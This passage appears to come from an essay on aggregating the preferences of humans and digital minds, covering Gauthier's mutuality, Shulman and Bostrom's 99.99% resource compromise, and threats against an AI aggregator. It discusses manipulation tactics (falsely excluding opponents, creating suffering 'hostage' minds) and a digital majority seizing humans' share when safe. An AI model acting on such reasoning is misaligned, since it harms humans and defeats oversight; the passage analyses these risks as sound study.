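The minority could also pay the majority to leave it alone. The 51 would gain only 0.51 units from the persecution, so just over 0.01 units from each of the 49 would be enough. But a majority that can take anything by voting could demand almost 49 units if it realises how badly the minority wants to avoid persecution. Side payments therefore work well only if the minority already has rights that protect its property and keep the majority from using torture to raise the price.

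### Those with nothing to offer

Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Many people will see this as a good reason to reject his theory. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weights based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right". They add that such weights give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their bargaining power.

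A requirement to cooperate can also become a pretext for excluding minds. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether discriminating against digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and note that people have used similar positions to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. In the example with one hundred minds, the forty who prefer plan B would win by 40 to 39 if they persuaded the aggregator to exclude 21 of the other sixty as uncooperative. Killing 21 opponents would have the same effect on the count, but falsely accusing them would be much easier. The forty could also provoke some of the sixty into refusing to cooperate and then report them.

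Defenders of a narrow circle reply that those inside it can care about those outside. According to Arbital, people who want to protect animals shouldn't need to seize control of the AI, because most of humanity would gain little from hurting animals in a future with such advanced technology, and a small group that strongly objected could prevail. Suppose that five people in a hundred would each lose half a unit if the AI allowed some cruel practice, and the other 95 would each gain 0.02 units. The practice loses by 2.5 to 1.9. But if the 95 each gained 0.03 units, the practice would win by 2.85 to 2.5. The animals' suffering isn't counted in either case, so their safety depends on whether a few people object strongly enough to outweigh what everyone else gains.

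### Counting welfare without giving influence

An aggregator could meet many of these objections by separating a mind's welfare (how well its life goes) from its influence (how much its preferences about everything else affect decisions). The cooperation condition would then apply only to influence. Spiders would have a claim to be spared pain, but their preferences about how many webs the future contains would not count. A person who lost influence for cheating would still be protected from cruelty. The aggregator would need an account of welfare that goes beyond getting what one wants, so it would no longer be a pure preference aggregator.

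The split handles simple cases of creation well. If B's backers make 21 supporters, or a thousand, the aggregator counts the new minds' welfare but not their views on the two plans, and A wins by 60 to 40. But B's backers could still create minds that suffer unless B goes ahead. If each would lose one unit of welfare under A, 21 of them would be enough for B to win again.

These minds are in effect hostages. They are harder to make than voters, since a program that merely prefers B would no longer count. An aggregator that wants to satisfy their preferences has to deliver plan B, but one that cares about their welfare could instead offer to remove whatever makes them suffer under plan A, which may be easier. This wouldn't work if the makers had hidden the minds or built them to refuse the offer.

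The split protects much less against threats, because the welfare of the stranger the torturer is holding still counts in full. If the torturer is counted, the aggregator gives in once the chance of torture reaches 0.04%, and excluding the torturer raises that threshold only to 0.1%. Losing influence is also a weak punishment, since one voice among billions almost never changes a decision.

The aggregator would be better protected if it counted only coalition members' preferences, because nobody could then put pressure on it by threatening outsiders. But this protection weakens as members care more about outsiders. If members bore the whole loss from giving in to a threat and weighted outsiders' welfare at a hundredth of their own, they would give in once the chance of torture was above about 10%. If they weighted it at a tenth, they would give in above about 1%.

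### The 99.99% compromise as a bargain

Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which digital super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. It would satisfy both sides without anyone having to decide which deserves more. Suppose the alternative is a struggle in which the winner takes everything, and each side values winning at 1 and losing at 0. If the compromise is worth 0.9 to humans and 0.9999 to the other side, humans should accept it unless their chance of winning is above 90%, and the other side should accept it unless its own chance is above 99.99%. Both therefore gain whenever humans' chance of winning is between 0.01% and 90%.

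The figure of 0.9 depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to humans.

| How value to humans rises with resources | Value of a 0.01% share, compared with everything |
|---|---|
| It stops rising before humans have 0.01% | 100% |
| As the logarithm, if the total is $10^{40}$ times an amount worth nothing | 90% |
| As the logarithm, if the total is $10^{20}$ times that amount | 80% |
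| As the square root | 1% |
| In proportion | 0.01% |

Someone who mainly wants long and happy lives for humans already alive is probably near the top of the table, because advanced technology could provide such lives using a tiny share of the vast resources available. Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with human civilisation is near the bottom and would lose almost everything by accepting. The commenter who criticised equal weights on Arbital similarly pointed out that many people have preferences about the whole world, not only their own lives.

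The digital minds also can't take part in the original negotiation, because most of them won't exist yet. At first, the bargain would be between living people who disagree about what the future should contain. The digital minds would inherit that bargain, and by the time they held most of the power, humans might have nothing left to offer them. A contract that kept adjusting to each side's bargaining power would then give humans less and less.

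The small size of the human share gives humans some protection. A digital majority could gain only 0.01% of all resources by taking it, so even a purely selfish majority should leave humans alone if an attack carried more than a one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything. But if taking the share were completely safe, as persecution was for Cederborg's 51%, even this tiny gain would be enough reason to take it.

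Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement. This is the method B's backers used, since the existing population would be making minds that agree with it. They consider the objection that engineering consent is wrong, and that many people would be uneasy about parents who engineered their children's dispositions. They reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas human parents can leave the matter to nature. They also compare humans' privileges to the support societies give to other minorities with expensive needs, including disabled people and the British Royal Family.

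These replies make a reasonable case for creating minds that are content to give up 0.01%. But anyone who accepts the replies can no longer object to the 21 newcomers just because their makers chose their preferences. They would have to object that B's backers acted without agreement in order to overturn a decision, while the supermajority would uphold a compromise that both sides had accepted beforehand.

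The new minds would also have to pass on their loyalty when they designed their successors. If each generation had a 99.9% chance of succeeding and nobody corrected the failures, the arrangement would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand generations. Digital minds might go through that many generations quickly. The chance could be much higher if the minds checked one another's designs.

Institutions might also help. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommended paying AIs for their work and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. Such contracts would be safest if AIs relied on the same courts to enforce agreements among themselves. Breaking their contracts with humans would then gain the AIs 0.01% of all resources but might undermine the legal system that protected the rest.
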